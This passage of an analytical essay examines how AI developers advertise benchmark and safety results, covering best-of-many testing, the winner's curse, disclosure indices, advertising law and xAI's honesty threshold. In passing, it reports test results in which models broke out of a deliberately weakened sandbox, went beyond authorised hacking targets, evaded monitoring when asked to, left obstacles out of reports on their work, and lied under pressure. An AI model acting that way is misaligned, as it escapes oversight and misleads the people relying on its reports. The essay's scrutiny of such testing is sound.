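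Anthropic's comparisons have similar problems. On one coding test, its table compares Fable 5.2 at very high effort (49.1%) with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort (41.1%). On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and an OpenAI model 61%, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. A buyer probably can't learn much from that comparison, because one model may have been given easier tasks.

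Some differences in settings are legitimate. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions on another coding test, asking it to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files, and said it hadn't tuned the instructions to the test. They resembled the instructions Astra gets in OpenAI's coding product, so the score may be closer to what customers experience. Buyers need to know which settings a test used, because identical settings are better for comparing models, and each company's usual settings are better for comparing products.

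### Reporting the best of many attempts

If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be luck. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu apologised after one of its teams used about 30 accounts to test an image-recognition system some 200 times on the ImageNet benchmark, which allowed two tests a week.

The best-known recent dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of its head-to-head votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some large companies had tested many private versions of a model, published the one that did best and withdrawn the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

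An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose the 27 versions are all equally good, and each one's rating has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that chance typically moves it by about that much. The expected inflation is

expected inflation = (expected highest of N random draws, in standard errors) × standard error

With 27 versions, we would expect the highest score to be about 2 standard errors above the average, so the published rating would be about 20 points too high. With three versions, it would be about 8 points too high. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three private versions at a time, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. They also want the Arena to publish every score permanently so that readers can see how many attempts a company made.

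Singh and colleagues found that large companies also had the advantage of receiving more data from the Arena. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. This data is useful for training. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way gets better at the kind of question Arena users ask, but it may not get better at anything else.

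The Arena's operators rejected much of this. They said that private testing was open to all developers, that they had made the policy public, and that it wasn't unfair to one company if another chose to submit more models. They also disputed some of the paper's figures, including its estimate of how often open models appeared.

The operators have a good point about product development. If the 27 versions differ in quality, testing them is a sensible way to find the one people prefer. The luck in that version's rating should also fade if the Arena collects enough new votes on the published model. But product development doesn't justify hiding the other scores, and a company can advertise its launch-day rank before the new votes arrive. The option to test many versions is open to everyone, but it is of little use to developers who don't know about it.

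Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the rankings. Several of them worked at Cohere, which trains models that compete on the Arena, and they began the study after concluding that one of Cohere's models was getting too few votes. They disclosed this in the paper. They also submitted private model versions of their own to measure the benefit of private testing, so they had direct evidence that the Arena allowed it.

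#### The model that nobody could download

Meta advertised second place on the Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranking was for an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the Arena tested the version that developers could download, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement and denied training on test questions. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

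Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Branford and Kraft report. LeCun knew the company well, but he didn't lead the Llama team and had left Meta by the time of the interview. His remark supports the claim that Meta chose a different version for each test, but it doesn't show that Meta invented any scores.

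Choosing among versions is easier to spot than choosing among settings. OpenAI states that its published scores are the highest at any effort setting. If a model's scores at several settings are close together, chance slightly inflates the highest one, for the same reason as on the Arena. The effect is probably much smaller than with 27 versions because there are fewer settings and higher effort usually does improve performance.

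### Treating small leads as real

Even if every company tested one version once, under the same conditions, the winner's score would still tend to be too high. A model usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the test happened to suit it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder for an item is often the one who most overestimated its value.

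*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 14 benchmarks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. At the time of the study, 173 models had scores on it, and two tied for first place with 79.2%.

To estimate how much of that was luck, they drew 268 problems at random from the 500, ranked the models on those alone, and checked how much better the winner did on the draw than on the full test. They did this 5,000 times. A smaller test is noisier than a large one, so they scaled the result down:

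estimated inflation = √(268/500) × average of (winner's score on the draw − its score on all 500 problems)

This gave 0.9 points, so the leaders' corrected score is 78.3%. The record on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500.

Those seven records could still be real improvements, because each previous record holder had also won partly through luck, so some of the inflation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Xu and colleagues estimated the 0.9 points from one snapshot of the leaderboard, and the figure may have differed earlier in the year. But the comparison is a good reason not to choose a model because of a lead that small. The method put 13 models in the top group, with too little evidence to say which was best.

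The correction seems to work. When Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to check it, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. Bigger tests would also help, but their cost rises quickly because halving the inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need around 2,000.

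The winner's curse affects even a secret benchmark that nobody has tried to game. The discussion above does not cover companies that train a model to do well on a particular test.

Small leads appear in launch material, for example on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out scientific research on a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published slightly different scores for the same models. Anthropic's older figures come from the table it released with Fable 5.1, as reported by Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products.

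| Model | Score in Anthropic's tables | Score in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The differences are about as large as chance would produce, since Vellum puts the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. They also don't seem intended to make competitors look bad, because Anthropic reported a higher score for OpenAI's best model than OpenAI did.

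In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a new high on this test, beating GPT-6 Astra by 9 points. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's own September figure for GPT-6 Astra gives 73.6%, just below Fable 5.2's score. Adding them to the figure in Anthropic's table gives 77.1%, above it. Either way, the gap between the two companies' newest models is too small, given the noise, to justify advertising it.

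### Safety as a selling point

Companies sometimes advertise safety. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model, both in the launch post and in the headline of its forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. News outlets repeated the phrase, including Engadget in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. This is some evidence that OpenAI thinks a reputation for alignment helps sell a model.

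The table traces this claim and three others to the tests behind them.

| Claim | Test | Who ran it | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra is the world's most aligned model | Computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour | OpenAI | One older OpenAI model, three Claude models |
| GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases | Difficult or impossible hacking tasks | OpenAI | One older OpenAI model |
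| Mythos 5.2 broke the rules of its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios | More than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox | Anthropic | Four other Claude models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show little misaligned behaviour, much like Opus 4.8 | An automated assessment | Anthropic | Other Claude models |

#### The most aligned model in the world

OpenAI's claim depends on one test that includes another company's models. Astra caused a harmful or unintended outcome in 2.4% of the tasks, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 22% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. These large differences are reasonably good evidence that Astra behaves better than those models on tasks of this kind.

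They are much weaker evidence about the world. OpenAI published no result on this test for any Google, xAI or Chinese model. It also tested the models in a simplified setup without the extra protections that its customers normally get, and noted that the companies' built-in safeguards still differed. Lower in the post, OpenAI more accurately claims that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other leading models it tested.

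It would also help to know how OpenAI chose the tasks. If a company collects tasks on which its previous model misbehaved and then trains the next model to avoid those mistakes, the next model will do better on those tasks than on new ones. A similar question applies to the hacking test, which OpenAI designed after its models broke into Hugging Face. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

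OpenAI revised its safety report on the model six days after publishing it. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and how the hacking test related to training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This is an important limitation on a claim to be the most aligned model in the world, but OpenAI added it nearly a week after the headlines appeared.

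A score of 0% is more reassuring the more times the company ran the test. By a common statistical rule, a model that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. That is about 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000.

OpenAI did disclose some bad news in its launch post, reporting that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, The Next Web credited the company for including this in its launch material, but described Astra as a model that sometimes tries to evade monitoring. That description goes further than OpenAI's evidence, because the tests explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Developers that publish unflattering results can expect some coverage of this kind, which gives them a reason to publish fewer.

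OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, opens with better work at lower cost and leaves safety until just before the prices. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, were more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work, and were at first easier to jailbreak. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after finding the jailbreak problem. The two launches are consistent with a company advertising alignment only when it has improved, but they are too few to prove a pattern.

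#### Breaking out of the sandbox

Anthropic made more modest claims for Fable 5.2. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also puts safety after coding, cybersecurity and science. The company said the new models matched or outperformed its recent ones on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

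In one test, models work inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer) that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. They can complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports how often each model used passwords or files outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios | Approximate number out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 |
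| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about three or four scenarios, which is too few to show that either is safer.

Anthropic compared Mythos only with its own models, so the test can't show how it ranks in the industry. The company also said that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release. Outside testing is better than none, but naming the testers in an announcement isn't the same as reporting their findings.

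For the earlier launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on an automated assessment and made the modest claim that their level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's later result of 39% in the sandbox suggests that a model can have a low average on a broad assessment and still fail often on a particular kind of task. A buyer who planned to let the model work unsupervised would have wanted to know the sandbox result.

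### What advertising law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US federal law against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they advertise it. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as test results, the company must have at least that much proof. A true statement can also be deceptive if it leaves a false overall impression, and a footnote doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

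Companies have more legal leeway with puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no sensible buyer would rely on them. "The world's most intelligent model" is probably puffery, but "the most aligned model" is a harder case. OpenAI could argue that alignment has no agreed measure, so nobody can prove the claim false. A critic could answer that OpenAI published test results alongside the claim and so invited customers to treat it as fact.

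A neglected argument for a common safety benchmark is that, without one, each company can come first on its own test. If the industry accepted one, "safest" would have a meaning that regulators and competitors could check, and a company that came third could no longer safely use the word.

#### Pieces Technologies and later cases

The case closest to benchmark marketing involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals an AI product for summarising patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

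The company settled in September 2024. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

A severe-error rate below one in 100,000 summaries is very hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be reasonably confident that the true rate was that low. The reported rate would also depend on which errors counted as severe. A company that counted only errors likely to kill a patient could report a much lower rate than one that also counted a wrong dose of a mild drug.

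In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had said that its facial-recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. The agency alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim. In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which claimed that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the agency, Workado had built the software mainly for academic writing, and it was only 53% accurate on general text.

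A developer makes a mistake similar to Workado's when it presents a result on one narrow safety test as a general fact about its model. But these cases involved fairly small companies and claims that a regulator could easily test. It would be much harder to bring a case over a launch post with 40 results, a page of footnotes and a headline that might be puffery. The penalties have also been mild, so large developers probably worry more about an embarrassing correction than about a fine.

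Competitors can also sue over false advertising, and they have the expertise to rerun each other's tests. They may be reluctant to sue, since most of them publish comparisons with similar weaknesses. Investors are also an audience for benchmark results. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 shortly before its expected stock market debut, and companies that sell shares face separate rules against misleading investors.

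### The companies' case for advertising scores

Developers could reasonably reply that the alternatives to benchmarks are worse. OpenAI's launch post also quotes praise from customers, including the software company Cognition, the trading firm Jane Street and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and nobody else can repeat their private tests. But anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark to check the company's number, as Epoch AI did with o3 and the Arena did with Llama 4.

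The companies themselves disclosed most of the weaknesses described above. OpenAI and Anthropic both explain in footnotes where settings differ, which scores come from a less restricted version of a model and where tasks are missing. Some of the comparisons will still mislead readers who skip the footnotes, but a company that wanted to deceive its customers could have left the footnotes out.

Companies sometimes build their own tests for good reasons. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen old software flaws during training, so it made a new test from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the established test and 39% on the new one. The new flaws may have been harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not be exploitable, but its decision to run a second test after a perfect score suggests that it cared about more than impressive numbers.

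Companies do not always recommend their highest-scoring model. Mediasat points out that Anthropic still suggests the cheaper Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although Fable 5.2 beat it on nearly every test the company ran.

This defence is much stronger for capability than for safety. OpenAI compared Astra with other companies' models on three-quarters of its capability results but on only one of its six safety results. Customers also can't rerun an internal test. Some secrecy is needed to prevent gaming, but an outside tester could run the same secret test on several companies' models. OpenAI's system card for Astra already has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. If the institute also ran its tests on Claude and Gemini, and the companies agreed in advance to let it publish the results, OpenAI could put them in its launch table next to the coding scores.

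## Which safety results companies publish and which they leave out

A system card can include many more safety results than a launch post, and leading developers often use it to report results from their own tests. They publish far fewer results on tests that other companies also use. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness and truthfulness as well as safety. The developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results for capability and five of 63 for responsible AI.

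Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. The developers of Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 reported none.

The count makes developers look more secretive than they are because it covers only benchmarks that Stanford HAI chose. It measures how easily outsiders can compare models rather than how much testing companies do. OpenAI wrote three of the nine responsible-AI tests, and its rivals may not want to adopt those three. A company that published results from a hundred internal tests would get no credit for them.

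### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest record of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published three times since 2023. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, on subjects from training data to whistleblower protection, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time.

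| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' own search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies wrote for the Index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that a scorecard can get companies to disclose more. After the researchers asked for reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the increase. Companies also disclosed more about security in 2025. The White House study found that 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 disclosed their measures, some for the first time because of the Index. But a company can write down what it already does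 without spending much, so these disclosures are weak evidence that a scorecard would raise a safety budget.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed most of the indicators. They kept nine of the 100 the same, added 55 new ones, and reworked the rest, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do. Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Half as many companies sent in reports as the year before, and the 2025 edition included Chinese companies for the first time.

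Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. It is unclear how much of Meta's 29-point fall or Mistral's 37-point fall has the same cause. The researchers could find out by scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

The gap between published results on capability and risk appears in the 2025 data alone. This table shows how many of the 13 companies published each kind of result that year.

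| Subject of the tests | Published results | Published enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released their models. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

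Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. Customers who want only a minimum standard of safety give developers much the same incentive.

### What model cards contain

The developers in the Index are mostly large companies, but thousands of smaller ones also release models, usually on the website Hugging Face with a model card. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 of these cards in *AI Transparency Atlas*. For each of 11 topics, they recorded whether the card gave specific details, only mentioned the topic or left it out.

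More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias, and about 20% covered interpretability. Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half of the cards, but interpretability is the only such topic below half in the figures they give. The bigger problem is that many cards that mentioned safety or bias gave few details.

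In one study, three AI models graded the public documentation of 50 AI systems. Safety topics were worth more points than technical ones. Each system could earn up to four points for describing tests of deceptive behaviour. Across all 50, developers lost 148 of the 200 points available for this topic, more than on any other.

xAI did well in this grading, at around 80%, in the same month that the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100. The two projects looked at different Grok models and asked for different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave the most weight to safety topics, while about a third of the Index concerns training data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on which scorecard a reader happens to see.

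The standard template may partly explain the missing safety results. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original model card, proposed in 2019, has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety tests. When they collected the published results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they found 11 capability results and no safety results. A better template would help when developers forgot to report safety results, but not when they never ran the tests or left out results they didn't like.

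#### Popular models are no better documented

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more popular models come with more safety information, as we might expect if the people who download models wanted it. The study covered the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It counted the safety-related keywords in each model's card, using a list based on US government guidance, and compared the counts with the number of downloads.

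Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the number of safety keywords in its card. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The researchers conclude that safety documentation is not "demand-driven".

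That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. A keyword count can't distinguish a detailed test from a stock warning that a model "may generate harmful content". All 500 models were already very popular, so the study can't show whether documentation helps a model reach the top 500. Developers also tend to reuse cards across many models. Qwen models made up 19% of the sample, and their downloads could differ enormously even when their cards were nearly identical.

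Open-weight models are also free to download, so a developer doesn't lose a sale when a sparse model card puts someone off. A hospital negotiating a contract for a closed model can ask for test results before it signs. In the Transparency Index, the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may mean that business customers ask for test results. But those three also wrote their own reports for the Index, and companies that did so tended to score higher.

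### Why safety results stay on internal tests

Scores on shared safety benchmarks usually come from someone other than the model's developer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for tests of agents, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The collection draws heavily on public leaderboards, so it probably understates how much developers report, but that wouldn't explain why the two kinds of test differ so much.

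#### No accepted test

Developers can fairly say that there is no agreed way to measure safety. Stanford HAI points out that fairness depends on context, since a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. No good test exists for risks such as a model hiding its intentions. An internal test can also be better than a public one, because a company can design it around its own product and keep the questions secret.

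This explains only part of the gap. Stanford HAI adds that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks are easier to measure consistently across models, yet developers differ widely in whether and how they report them. Companies publish results from capability benchmarks even though those benchmarks have many flaws too.

#### Fear of looking worse than silent rivals

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 sources published afterwards, on seven subjects including bias, offensive content, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant a source reported nothing, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

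That comparison is a little unfair to developers. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on these seven subjects, so those studies were bound to cover them in more detail than a general report on a new model. The subjects also leave out catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The ten interviews with people at companies and nonprofits that develop models are more revealing. One interviewee at a company said firms don't want to look bad on environmental costs, "so they just don't report anything". Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

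In theory, buyers could discourage this kind of silence by assuming the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this would work. Suppose four companies have attack success rates of 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and buyers assume that any company that doesn't publish has the average rate, 18%. The two safest companies gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that the remaining two average 30%, so the company at 20% publishes too. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that it has the highest rate.

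This hasn't happened with AI safety. For it to happen, buyers would have to know that a company had run the test, notice that the result was missing and care enough to hold it against the company. If they don't, the company that publishes its 10% may look like the only one with a problem. A public leaderboard can help by testing companies whether or not they volunteer, or by showing a conspicuous blank for those that refuse.

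#### Security and lawsuits

Some safety results are dangerous to publish in full, such as a detailed account of how testers got help with a biological weapon. That danger justifies keeping the questions and answers secret, but not the score. MLCommons, for example, publishes AILuminate grades but keeps the official prompts secret. Companies may also overstate how much secrecy they need. Anthropic and Google gave security as a reason for withholding some of the information the Transparency Index asked for, but both disclosed enough about protecting their models from theft to earn the index's point on that topic.

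Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits, because a customer harmed by a model could use the company's own tests as proof that it knew of the risk. All 13 companies in the Index published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. However, keeping results private gives only partial protection, because a court can order a company to hand them over. Careful testing can also be evidence that a company acted responsibly.

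The simplest explanation for why companies leave out safety results is probably that publishing them brings little commercial reward, although this is an inference from the interviews and the disclosure counts. Capability results help to sell a model, and companies publish them despite their flaws. Safety results seldom help sales, so a missing standard, a security concern or a lawyer's caution is more likely to stop companies from publishing them.

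### A public benchmark as a release threshold

xAI is an unusual case because it once tied the release of its models to a score on a public safety benchmark. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) listed benchmarks that the company might use but left the thresholds open. For a test of practical virology, it gave "X%", with 15% as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best AI models already scored 35.4%.

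xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025). A month later, it published a full Risk Management Framework, which covered malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025).

For loss of control, xAI's framework relied on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model stays honest under pressure. A tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, records its answer, and then asks what it believes without that pressure. The first answer counts as a lie if the model knowingly contradicted its belief. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI's condition for release was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2", so a model that lied in 490 of 1,000 such situations would pass.

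AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This seems right, since a model could answer short questions honestly and still do something dangerous during a long task. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that xAI set a separate limit for misuse, requiring Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, but didn't say whether Grok had met it.

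Unlike most companies' danger thresholds, xAI's was measurable, and outsiders could check the result. But 50% was too lenient. A threshold of 5% might have forced xAI to do some real work on honesty.

xAI (2025) replaced the document that December with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which states that it complies with California's new law. xAI (2026) updated it the following June with terms from the EU's code of practice. Both versions list a tendency to deceive the user among the behaviours that xAI evaluates.

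MASK was still in use in April 2026, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a "modified version" of the benchmark. An outsider who ran the original and got a different score couldn't tell whether xAI had made a mistake or the modifications explained the difference. xAI also penalises undesirable behaviour during training, partly in settings designed to provoke it. Readers would need to know how closely those settings resemble MASK to judge what a good score means.

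### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes much more about risk than xAI does, but its public documents can still be misleading. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

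Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold those examples, since describing what a monitoring system misses could help people evade it. But the examples would also embarrass the company. When a detail is both dangerous and embarrassing, outsiders can't tell which concern led a company to withhold it.

An outside reviewer can partly solve this problem by stating whether the withheld material makes the company look better or worse, without revealing the details. METR did this for monitoring in its review. Scorecards that rely on public documents would miss any such difference between the published and withheld material.

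### What the law now requires

The European Union and California have both begun to require some disclosure. Chae and colleagues note that the EU and California rules on safety risks apply mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and California's threshold is ten times the EU's.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the safety rules | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
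| What developers must publish | A summary of the training data, for all general-purpose models | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| What goes to regulators | Technical documentation, including test results, on request; serious incidents | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from models used inside the company |

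California requires only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and risk summaries. They may remove trade secrets and details that could threaten security, but they must generally explain what kind of information they removed and why. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must test them, including by simulating attacks, but they don't have to publish every score.

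Neither set of rules requires companies to use the same safety tests, so a developer can comply fully and still publish results that nobody can compare with a rival's. The thresholds may also become less useful over time, because a company that learns to train an equally dangerous model with less computation could fall below them.

Companies have been slow to publish the training-data summaries that EU law requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI by March 2026. It found five from other developers, mostly open-source ones, and four of those met its standard, so compliance is feasible. The requirement had applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026.

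xAI's revisions and the Future of Life Institute's observations suggest that companies have responded more readily to requirements for safety frameworks. It is too early to say whether they also publish more safety results. The Transparency Index gathered most of its information before the EU rules applied, and all seven models in Stanford HAI's comparison came out before California's law took effect in January 2026.

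These counts are still useful as a baseline. If Stanford HAI repeated its comparison with the same 18 benchmarks, it could show whether developers had begun to report the results they previously left out. Current laws probably won't lead them to do so, because they don't require it. A regulator could require every large developer to report one shared test for each major risk alongside the developer's own tests, although developers would then have more reason to game the shared tests.

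## Whether a better safety score means a safer system

Making every developer report results on the same safety tests would achieve little if the tests measured something other than safety. A company could spend more and climb the ranking while its models stayed as dangerous as before, even if it never tried to game the tests. Since 2024, several research groups have checked what safety benchmarks measure and found that many measure safety poorly.

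### Scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a four-step method to test whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
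3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they treated it as general capability.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

Model i's capability score is

capabilityᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ zᵢⱼ

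where zᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j, and vⱼ is that benchmark's weight from step 3. The measure of agreement in step 4 is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high was hardly measuring anything separate. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means safer.

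| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
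| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Their scores can still be accurate, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful whatever the reason. But the developer can get that improvement by training a bigger model, which it wants to do anyway, so a ranking on such a test gives it little reason to increase its safety budget.

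The criticism applies less to jailbreak leaderboards, the most common kind of safety leaderboard. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability, so a developer couldn't expect to move up a jailbreak ranking just by training a bigger model. But a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test is good, because a test that assigned scores at random would also have one.

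These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 26 models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen to Mixtral 8x22B, and such large differences in capability would show up in almost any test. Today's leading models are closer in capability, so it may explain less of the difference between their safety scores.

### Whether the finding held up

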